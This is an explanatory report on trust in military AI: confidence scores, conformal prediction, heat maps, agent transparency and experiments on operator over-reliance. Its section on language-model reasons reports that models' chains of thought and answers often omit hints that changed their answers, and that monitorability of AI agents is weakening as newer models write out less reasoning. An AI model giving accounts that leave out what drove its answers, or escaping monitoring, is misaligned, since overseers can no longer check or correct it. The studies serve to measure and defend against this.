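Testers check a classifier's confidence scores by running it on images whose correct labels they know, grouping the results by score, and comparing each group's average score with the share of the classifier's labels that were right. This table gives invented results for 1,000 vehicles.

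| Score | Labels | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 116 | 58% | 2 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 216 | 72% | 8 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 430 | 86% | 10 |

The classifier is overconfident, most of all where its scores are highest. An operator who stopped checking the 500 labels with scores above 90 per cent would expect about 20 errors among them, but there are 70. The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, is the average of the gaps, weighted by each one's share of the labels. Here it is 7.8 percentage points.

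Engineers can often fix this by adjusting the display, for example by showing 86 per cent wherever the software calculates 96. But calibration alone does not make a score useful. This classifier is right 76 per cent of the time overall, so a display that showed "76%" beside every label would be well calibrated but would not help anyone tell right labels from wrong ones. The score also has to differ between easy and hard cases, a property similar to what Lee and See call "resolution" in trust.

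A display can also list the labels that remain plausible. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described one way to do this, conformal prediction, at a US Army workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). The method works with any black-box model. Testers choose a measure of how badly a label fits the model's output, such as 100 minus the label's percentage. They calculate it for the correct label of each image in a test set and find the value that 95 per cent of the results fall below. If that value is 88, the display lists every label to which the model gives more than 12 per cent. For an image given 60 per cent for tank, 30 for self-propelled gun and 10 for truck, the display would list "tank or self-propelled gun". The list shows the operator how uncertain the model is and between which labels.

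The list should contain the right label 95 per cent of the time, but only on average. Roth warned that it could be wrong every time for a group that makes up less than 5 per cent of cases. If 4 per cent of vehicles had snow camouflage, the list could omit the right label for all of them and still meet the target. Roth proposes requiring 95 per cent within each of several groups, which may overlap, such as vehicles in snow and vehicles at night. Developers have to specify the groups in advance, so they must anticipate conditions such as snow.

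### Why scores go wrong when conditions change

A well-calibrated score can become wrong when the mix of vehicles changes, even if the software does not. Suppose half the vehicles in the test images were tanks, and "tank" labels with a score of 80 per cent were right 80 per cent of the time. The unit then moves to a sector where only one vehicle in ten is a tank. If tanks and trucks look the same as before, a score of 80 per cent is still evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of a tank, but the odds before seeing the image are now 1 to 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 9, so the probability of a tank is about 31 per cent, although the screen still shows 80.

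Confidence scores can also mislead when a vehicle is unfamiliar. A simple classifier that labels images "tank" or "truck" might calculate its confidence as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how far the image lies from the boundary between the two labels. Confidence is 88 per cent when s is 2 and 98 per cent when s is 4. An image unlike anything in the training data can lie far from the boundary, so the classifier may be most confident about a vehicle it has no basis for identifying. The Air Force's experimental target recogniser was similarly overconfident on a task unlike the one it had been trained for.

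Basic conformal prediction fails in the same circumstances, because it assumes that new images resemble the test images. Roth described a newer algorithm that can tolerate unexpected changes, but it adjusts using feedback on which of its earlier lists contained the right label, and in combat that feedback may never be available.

### Too little data or too much noise

In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue that military systems should show operators two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, as when a vehicle is too blurred to identify. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant data, as when the enemy fields a vehicle that was not in the training images. More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

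A single percentage may not show whether a classifier is unsure because the image is poor or because the object is unfamiliar. In evidential learning, one of the techniques that Tomsett and colleagues describe, the network gives each label a number that grows with the evidence for it. A blurred vehicle of a familiar type might get 50 for "tank" and 50 for "truck", while a completely unfamiliar one might get 1 and 1. An ordinary display would show 50 per cent in both cases. The operator should ask for a better picture of the blurred vehicle. But a better picture of the unfamiliar one might not help the classifier, so the operator should disregard the label and identify the vehicle some other way.

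Tomsett and colleagues, who included researchers from British and American defence laboratories, wrote about coalition operations. Partners may assemble a coalition quickly, and an analyst may have to use another country's software without having trained on it. Operators in that position cannot learn from experience where a system tends to fail, so the system has to indicate in each case whether it is likely to fail.

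In one example, a classifier labels an enemy vehicle, and the explanation shows that the classifier relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so doubts the label. A second vehicle has a pattern that was not in the training data. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst, because explanations of a model's response to unfamiliar inputs may be meaningless. With a warning of high epistemic uncertainty, the analyst would know not to rely on the label.

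Tomsett and colleagues concede that this example is somewhat contrived and the technology is immature. Some methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty need a lot of extra computation, which is a problem because they expect coalition software to run on low-power devices near the front. The estimates are also hard to test because they depend heavily on assumptions made before the model saw any data. A low estimate only means that an input resembles the training data. A good inflatable tank resembles a real one, so the display might show little uncertainty of either kind.

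### What heat maps and Shapley values compute

Feature attributions divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each feature changes the model's score when it is added.

Suppose a classifier's tank score is 20 per cent with neither a gun barrel nor churned mud in the image, 60 per cent with only the barrel, 50 per cent with only the mud, and 92 per cent with both. The barrel adds 40 points if it comes first and 42 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 41. The mud adds 30 or 32, so its value is 31. Together they account for the full 72 points between 20 and 92. With 20 features there would be more than a million combinations to score, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

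Working out what score the model would give without the barrel is the hard part, because an image cannot have missing pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common solutions. The software can replace the missing feature with values from other images, regardless of what remains in the picture, or with values that usually accompany the remaining features.

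The way the software fills gaps can change the explanation. For example, a classifier might ignore barrels and respond only to mud, with an average score of 20 per cent. If the software fills gaps regardless of context, the barrel alone leaves the score at 20 per cent and mud raises it to 92, so the barrel gets 0 points and the mud gets 72. But barrels nearly always appear with mud in the data, so software that takes this into account might calculate a score of 84 per cent for the barrel alone. The barrel then gets 32 points and the mud 40. Both calculations are correct on their own assumptions, but the second would lead an analyst to believe that the classifier uses the barrel.

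Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, which studies should report along with their results. They cite research comparing six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two explanations ranked the features identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

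Heat maps apply the same idea to images by colouring the pixels or regions that supposedly mattered. The simplest kind shows the input gradients described in the previous section. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real image. Guided backpropagation traces the score back through the network and discards negative values on the way, which produces sharper pictures. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers to highlight broader regions.

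### Scrambling the model to test the map

A heat map that explains a model should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two features by two weights and adds the results. If the weights are 3 for the barrel and 1 for the mud, the gradient explanation is also 3 and 1, so replacing the weights with random numbers must change it.

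Adebayo and colleagues did the same to image classifiers, replacing the weights with random ones layer by layer until none of the network's learning remained. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the label no longer matched those in the original map.

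They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising them. Some of the resulting maps still looked plausible enough that the researchers thought an analyst might accept them.

The maps that failed looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A heat map that traces the outline of a tank may therefore show only where the edges are in the photograph, not why the classifier labelled the object a tank.

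Later work has made the verdicts on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites work by Binder and others showing that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high after scrambling because some of the image's own structure remains.

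Different similarity measures can also give conflicting results. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map scored 0.963 out of 1 for similarity after complete scrambling, which suggests little change, but only 10.9 per cent of the areas it had ranked in the top tenth remained there, about what chance would produce. Other methods still appear to fail by several measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from the SplitLRP method remained almost identical after researchers randomised the network's last three layers.

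*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to detectors, which draw boxes around objects such as vehicles. A military buyer could ask a vendor to run the same tests on the actual detector, using more than one similarity measure. Passing would be only a minimum requirement, because even an image of random noise generated from the model's weights would change if the weights were scrambled, though it would explain nothing.

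Even an accurate heat map shows which pixels mattered but not which of their features the model used. In Tomsett and colleagues' example, the analyst learns that the classifier relied on camouflage. A heat map would highlight the painted hull, which the analyst could equally take to mean that the classifier had recognised the hull's shape. A counterfactual image that changed only the paint would distinguish between these explanations. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary from the research programme behind that work, reports that users preferred explanation by example for images and LIME, an attribution method, for text. Those preferences do not establish whether the explanations were accurate.

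### The three levels of agent transparency

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which comes from US Army research, sets out what an AI system should show its operator. Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026), in *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI*, trace it to the theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives a situation, understands it and predicts what will happen next. For the river crossing discussed earlier, a display might show:

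- Level 1, what the system is doing: its status, actions and plans. "Send the tank company by the northern road."
- Level 2, why: its reasoning. "The northern road is shorter and its bridge can carry tanks."
- Level 3, what it expects: its predictions and, in the full version of the model, how uncertain they are. "Arrival before dawn, 72 per cent likely."

The SAT model is a useful checklist for designers, but it includes no method for making the displayed information true. At level 1, software can easily report the route it has recommended. Level 2 requires an attribution or written reason that reflects what drove the recommendation, and level 3 requires a calibrated score or a validated simulation. A display could include information at every level even if its reason was false and its forecast overconfident. Schaefer and colleagues write that applying the SAT principles builds trust, but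 in Jacovi and Miller's terms that trust would be warranted only if it depended on how well the system worked. Schaefer and colleagues also suggest that generative AI could explain technical outputs in ordinary language, which would make level 2 depend on a language model's account of the reasoning.

### Reasons written by language models

Many language models now write a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before giving an answer, and may include a shorter justification with the answer. The model generates both as text, and either can leave out something that affected the answer, even though both look like records of how the model reached its conclusion.

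Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint, such as a note in a multiple-choice question that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint leads the model to choose B, a faithful explanation should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 questions with six types of hint. When hints changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged them ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the model. The rate was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, and 53.9 per cent for hints about somebody's opinion. Staff work often includes both kinds, such as last week's draft plan or a remark that the commander favours the northern road.

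A model's short justification is usually less complete than its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models chose the wrong answer that a hint pointed to, and searched for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
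| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, although its chain of thought mentioned it 93 per cent of the time.

These percentages are approximate. The word "professor" can appear in a chain of thought with no statement that the professor's opinion determined the answer, and the search can miss answers that refer to the hint in other words. Some of the models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But under any plausible correction, the answers would still leave out some of what influenced them.

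Even when the written reasons include the one that mattered, a reader may be unable to identify it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a chain of thought by having the model finish the problem 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. If the model reached its original answer in 26 of the first 50 attempts and 47 of the second 50, the step raised the probability of that answer from 52 to 94 per cent. In a geometry problem, a step in which the model rechecked the position of a point had about that effect, while a similar-sounding step in which it rechecked the set-up of the problem had none.

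Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A model trained for the task did reasonably well on chains that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on those that ended in a right one. This limits its usefulness, because a reader doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong. The experiments mainly used mathematics problems and small models, so the results could differ for a large model drafting a battle plan.

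Newer models may leave less reasoning to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2026, found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The monitor is now commonly another language model that reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers studied the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer ones can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The researchers attributed this partly to the models' design and to efforts to save computing power. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that it had not intended this,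 according to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*.

This research is mainly about catching agents that misbehave, but it also matters for explanations. If a model can work out a plan without writing down the steps, the reasons it gives afterwards may not match the steps it took.

### Reading a fluent justification

A staff officer who receives a plan with a page of reasons should treat the page as a set of claims to check, not as evidence of how the model chose the plan. A sound reason supports the plan even if it did not influence the model. If one reason is that the northern bridge can carry tanks, for example, an engineer can confirm the load limit. A phrase such as "very likely to succeed" deserves less weight, because it is not a calibrated score unless somebody has checked how often plans described that way succeed.

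Omissions from the justification are harder to check. If the officer's request mentioned that the commander favours the northern road, the model may have followed that preference and then cited only the distance and the bridge. The officer can test this by deleting the remark and asking again in a new session. One repeat would prove little, because the same request can produce different plans. But if the model chose the northern road in 18 of 20 attempts with the remark and 9 of 20 without it, the commander's preference probably affected the recommendation, even if the written reasons don't mention it.

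The officer may have time for only a few such tests, and would have to suspect an influence before testing for it. The brief to the commander can therefore say that engineers have confirmed the bridge's load limit, but it should not say that the software chose the northern road because of that limit.

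## Laboratory experiments on explanations, effort and time pressure

A staff officer who has to check the reasons behind a plan may do so well, badly or not at all. Researchers can find out which by giving an explanation aid to some people and not to others. In the most useful experiments, they deliberately add errors to the AI's outputs and count both how many correct outputs people accept and how many incorrect ones.

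### Directing unmanned vehicles with an agent's advice

Some of the experiments closest to military work come from US Army research on the transparency of software agents. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants play the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

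Performance, trust and usability ratings all rose with transparency. Participants did not take longer to respond or have a higher workload, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both while improving calibration. An operator who always took the agent's first choice would have been right in five missions out of eight. Performance can rise above that level only if operators reject some wrong plans, so improvement in this task is better evidence that they can tell right plans from wrong ones than it would be with an agent that is nearly always right.

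The type of error may also explain why transparency helped. The agent's errors came from facts its reasoning left out, so someone who could see that reasoning could notice what was missing. For example, if an agent chooses a boat because it is the fastest vehicle available, an operator who has just read that the enemy has mined the channel can see why the plan is bad. The same display might do little to expose a mistake in the agent's calculations, because the operator would have nothing to compare them with.

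More information about an agent's reasoning can also make people worse at judging its advice. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Messages from a commander told participants whether there was activity in the area. Each participant saw one of three amounts of the agent's reasoning. The researchers counted accepting wrong suggestions as automation bias and rejecting right ones as distrust.

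Participants who saw RoboLeader's reasons were less complacent than those who saw none, but with the most detailed display, performance fell and automation bias rose. That display could add, for instance, that a report of dense fog was an hour old. The fog might have lifted since, and the report's age alone does not show how much weight the agent gave it. The researchers concluded that such ambiguous information encouraged complacency. When they repeated the task with participants who had more information about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Those participants may have needed the agent's reasons less because they could judge the route for themselves.

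### Game-playing agents, cyber defence and intelligence reports

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) of Charles River Analytics, an American research company, studied explanations for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points by moving along lines while avoiding enemies. A viewer could easily have credited the agents with tactics they had not learned. They seemed to hide from enemies and dodge them, but their performance dropped when the researchers removed a single enemy, which should have made the game easier.

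Eighteen people watched three agents play a game. Some saw only the game. The others also saw a graph of how badly the agent was misjudging its future score and how far the situation was from its training data, a written interpretation of the graph, and forecasts of how the agent would do if the board changed slightly. This second group scored 4.02 out of 5 for "user acceptance", against 2.67 for the first. The score came from four statements about whether the interface was easy to use and helped people understand how the agent would perform. It measured whether participants liked the aid, which the first group did not have, rather than how much they relied on the agent.

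Average trust was also higher with explanations (3.32 versus 2.6). Druce and colleagues call this difference significant in the abstract but not in the results section, where the p-value is 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That p-value matches a one-sided test, and an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.12. The group with explanations had also received about 15 minutes of training, while the other group had received less than five. When participants looked at still images from 36 games and predicted how well the agents would do, explanations made them only slightly more accurate. Druce and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have understood the agents significantly better.

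The company later tested discrimination more directly in RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability), a programme for the US Air Force. Charles River Analytics' *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* mentions several studies with human participants but gives no results. Druce described some results in an interview for an electronic-warfare podcast, summarised in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025). The researchers set up scenarios in which agents did well in some situations and badly in others. People given explanations were significantly better at saying what drove an agent's decisions and at deploying the agent appropriately.

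The improvement in deployment is evidence of better discrimination, which the Amidar study did not find. But participants with explanations also trusted the agent more overall, and this may not have been warranted, since the agent did badly in some of the situations. Druce did not report how many people took part, whether any were military or how large the improvements were.

*Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) introduces a test for people who defend military networks. The participant plays a senior analyst, and an AI acts as the junior analyst. The AI identifies who probably attacked a simulated network, predicts their next steps and explains both. The participant does not have enough working hours to fix every weakness, so they must decide which of the AI's warnings matter most. The simulation then shows which machines the attackers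 compromised. Wang and colleagues had not yet run the experiment with people when they published, so the paper provides no evidence about trust.

Their choice of model shows how making a system explainable can reduce its accuracy. They based the explanations on a nearest-neighbour method, which compares an attack with known examples, because novices would have found a decision tree's reasoning hard to follow. In tests, this method identified 93.2 per cent of attackers correctly, whereas naive Bayes, the most accurate of the five methods they tried, identified 98.5 per cent. In 1,000 attacks, that is about 68 errors instead of 15. To match an analyst who accepted every answer from naive Bayes, analysts using the explanations would have to catch more than 50 of those 68 errors without rejecting any right answers.

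In *PADTHAI-MM*, Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) built READIT, a tool that summarises text for people writing intelligence reports. They designed it around the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which turns the US intelligence community's standards for analysts into nine ratings, each from 0 to 3. A "High-MAST" version gave explanations and information about the AI, while a "Low-MAST" version had only the functions needed for the task. People used the tool for an intelligence reporting task and rated it.

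Cohen and colleagues expected users to rate the High-MAST version better on the MAST criteria, and they conclude that the study supports their design method. Such ratings can show that users noticed the features the designers had added, but not whether an analyst would spot a summary that left out the most important report. Cohen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which MAST-based features made a system seem more trustworthy without guaranteeing better results.

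### Confidence scores and explanations in civilian tasks

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores and feature attributions on the same task. In the first of two experiments, 72 people recruited online used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The correct answers came from census data. Participants earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. Some saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy.

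The scores helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, even if they had to decide whether to hand it a case without seeing its answer. But better calibration did not make the final decisions more accurate. In the second experiment, explanations of how much each fact had contributed to a prediction had no perceptible effect on calibration. Zhang and colleagues had thought such explanations might warn people about doubtful cases, in which no single fact stands out.

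Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve decisions only when people know things that make up for the model's errors. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time when its confidence is low, and a person is right 55 per cent of the time on the same cases. The person should trust the model less when its confidence is low, but overruling it in all of those cases will lead to five fewer correct decisions in every 100. A low confidence score is more useful to a military analyst who can ask for another image than to one who can only guess.

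Decisions can become more accurate without people getting better at telling the AI's right advice from its wrong advice, so accuracy alone, which some researchers have used to measure success, is a flawed measure. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect deception with help from an AI that was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for people alone. Every aid tested made decisions more accurate, but did so by making people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

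*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions, and Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school experiment. AI advice improved results, but explanations only made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. Greater acceptance can still be useful where people reject too much good advice. Researchers interpreted the effect of explanations on Israeli military personnel this way in experiments summarised in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

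*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. This evidence suggests that operators whose software is usually better than they are would often make results worse by overruling it. But a commander can't safely conclude from an average that operators should accept every output, especially where one wrong acceptance could kill civilians.

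These experiments predate current models. In some newer work, researchers show people how a system behaves instead of explaining each output. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent moving around a grid and then compared its behaviour before and after an update. They tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent. Some participants saw no demonstration, while others saw both versions of the agent in the same setting as before, in a random setting, or in a setting chosen to bring out informative differences. Demonstrations in the chosen setting made participants significantly better at detecting whether an update had helped or harmed the agent.

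An armed force that updates its targeting software could similarly show analysts a few images that the old and new versions label differently. The analysts would also need to know which label was right, so the method would not suit most draft plans.

### Making people think first

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to change when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong advice less often under these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

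As with the Pac-Man counterfactuals, however, participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to how much an aid helped them. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding thought, so results from motivated volunteers may overstate the benefit for a tired crew.

People who must make a judgement before seeing the AI's also need information to base it on. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), people recruited online decided whether to land a probe on Mars. The AI always judged the landing path correctly in one phase and was right 60 per cent of the time in another, with 90 participants in each. Its errors occurred under one condition, which the researchers did not reveal. All participants studied charts of the proposed path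 and gave their own verdict before they saw the AI's. Two-thirds also saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry before giving their verdict.

Participants who saw this context made better judgements before and after they learned the AI's verdict. They were also better at working out when the AI was likely to fail, which operators need to be able to do. The researchers achieved this without explaining how the AI worked. For an analyst using Maven, the equivalent might be to study the weather, terrain and recent activity in an area before looking at the yellow boxes. But Srivastava and colleagues set no time limit, and an analyst with about a minute for each decision might have to choose between studying the area and examining the vehicle.

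### Time limits, rewards and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effects of time pressure. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, rather than using the AI to help one's own reasoning. Their participants solved seven puzzles in which an obvious answer comes to mind but is wrong. In a well-known example of this type of puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

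Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one, although they consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

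In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle. In a third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed it. The last column shows d′, the measure of how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, calculated from the rates that Shaw and Nave report.

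| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

People with 30 seconds followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as its right ones, so they showed no sign of telling them apart. People with no time limit were hardly better at this, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The time limit did make people less accurate. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6 per cent of the puzzles under the limit and 46.9 per cent with unlimited time.

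Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender across all three experiments combined. These are the odds of following a wrong answer versus overriding it and getting the puzzle right. Under time pressure, the share of people who followed the wrong answer rose only from about 76 to 80 per cent. The share who corrected it fell from about 18 to 6 per cent, while the share who overrode it but still answered wrongly rose from about 6 to 14 per cent. The change came more from failed attempts to correct the chatbot than from greater willingness to believe it. An operator in a hurry may likewise doubt a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one.

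The rates of following wrong answers were high partly because the chatbot's wrong answer to each puzzle was the one many people would have reached without help, so some of those who "followed" it had probably thought of it already. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did. When a military classifier mistakes a good decoy for a tank, it is also hard to tell whether an operator who agrees has followed it, because the operator may have made the same mistake independently.

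Reward and feedback helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People given both overrode more than twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more right ones. They also became better at the puzzles, solving 64.2 per cent without the chatbot against 42.4 per cent for the group with neither reward nor feedback, which would have made the chatbot's errors easier to recognise. Because the same people received both, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even these participants followed most of the wrong answers. In combat, operators often do not learn whether an output was right.

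A current model would seldom get such puzzles wrong unless instructed to, so regular users might be even less alert to errors than the participants. Shaw and Nave suggest that confidence scores and explanations might encourage people to think harder, but they did not test this. The chatbot justified every answer, so their results do not show whether its justifications made people more careful or less.

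### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations may have helped in only some of these experiments because only some explanations made the advice easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea in five studies with 731 people, who used a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze.

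Solving a large maze takes time, but anyone can trace a path that the AI has drawn and see whether it runs into a wall. In hard mazes, showing people such a path made them less likely to accept wrong answers. People relied on the AI too much when its explanations were hard to use, and less so when they could earn more for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefits, and that over-reliance is therefore not an inevitable flaw in human thinking.

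A simple inequality expresses the operator's choice. A check is worth making when

e × k × L > c

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, k is the share of errors that the check catches, L is the loss from accepting a wrong output and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose software matches weapons to targets and 5 per cent of its pairings are unworkable. Each unworkable pairing that gets through in an exercise delays the crew by 30 minutes. Working out a pairing from scratch takes four minutes and catches 90 per cent of errors, so it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 30, or 1.35 minutes. Because the check takes longer than it saves, a crew that wanted only to save time would skip it. Now suppose the display lists the conditions that each pairing assumes, such as clear skies for an infrared-guided weapon. Comparing these with the forecast takes half a minute and catches 60 per cent of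 errors, which saves an average of 0.9 minutes. This check saves more time than it takes, so the same crew would have a reason to make it and would catch most errors instead of none.

The same aid could do harm when more is at stake. If a missed error lost the crew the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, the full check would save an average of 45 minutes and the quick one 30, which would easily justify the full check's extra three and a half minutes. But a crew used to the quick check might keep using it, and would then miss 40 per cent of the errors instead of 10.

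An explanation can also be quick to read but useless for checking the output. If it looks equally convincing beside right and wrong outputs, k is zero. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could see that a person's occupation had counted towards a prediction of high income, but they couldn't use this to find out what the person earned. A heat map over a tank's hull has the same weakness if it would look much the same over a decoy's. By contrast, participants in the experiment with unmanned vehicles could compare the agent's reasons with intelligence they already had.

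Developers could measure this in a seeded-error test by recording how long each check takes and how many errors it catches, with and without the explanation. They could then easily identify an aid that shortened checks but left more errors uncaught, even if operators liked it.

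## Simulator studies of learning a system's reliability through practice

An operator needs some idea of how likely an output is to be wrong to decide whether it is worth checking. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) note in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* that operators are more likely to accept advice they judge to be reliable. They may form that judgement from a briefing or from working with the system and seeing it fail. Simulators are good for comparing the two because researchers control when the system fails and can tell participants about the failures afterwards.

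### Practising with failures

Much of the evidence on training comes from a laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology, where participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system runs itself until something breaks, such as a valve. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which disappears after ten seconds. They also have two smaller tasks, which leave less time for checking.

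In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned 23 engineering students that a diagnostic aid could fail. For about half of them, it also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults. In the later test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Only 18 per cent of the students who had practised with missed alarms overlooked this fault, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only heard the warning. The second group learned more from this failure than from the warning. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 per cent of them overlooked it, compared with 18 per cent of the first group.

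On the last fault of the test, the aid failed in a different way, raising the alarm but giving the wrong diagnosis. The training made no difference here, and about three-quarters of the students in each group ordered the wrong repair. Students who had practised with missed alarms looked at the system's readings more often when all seemed well, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others.

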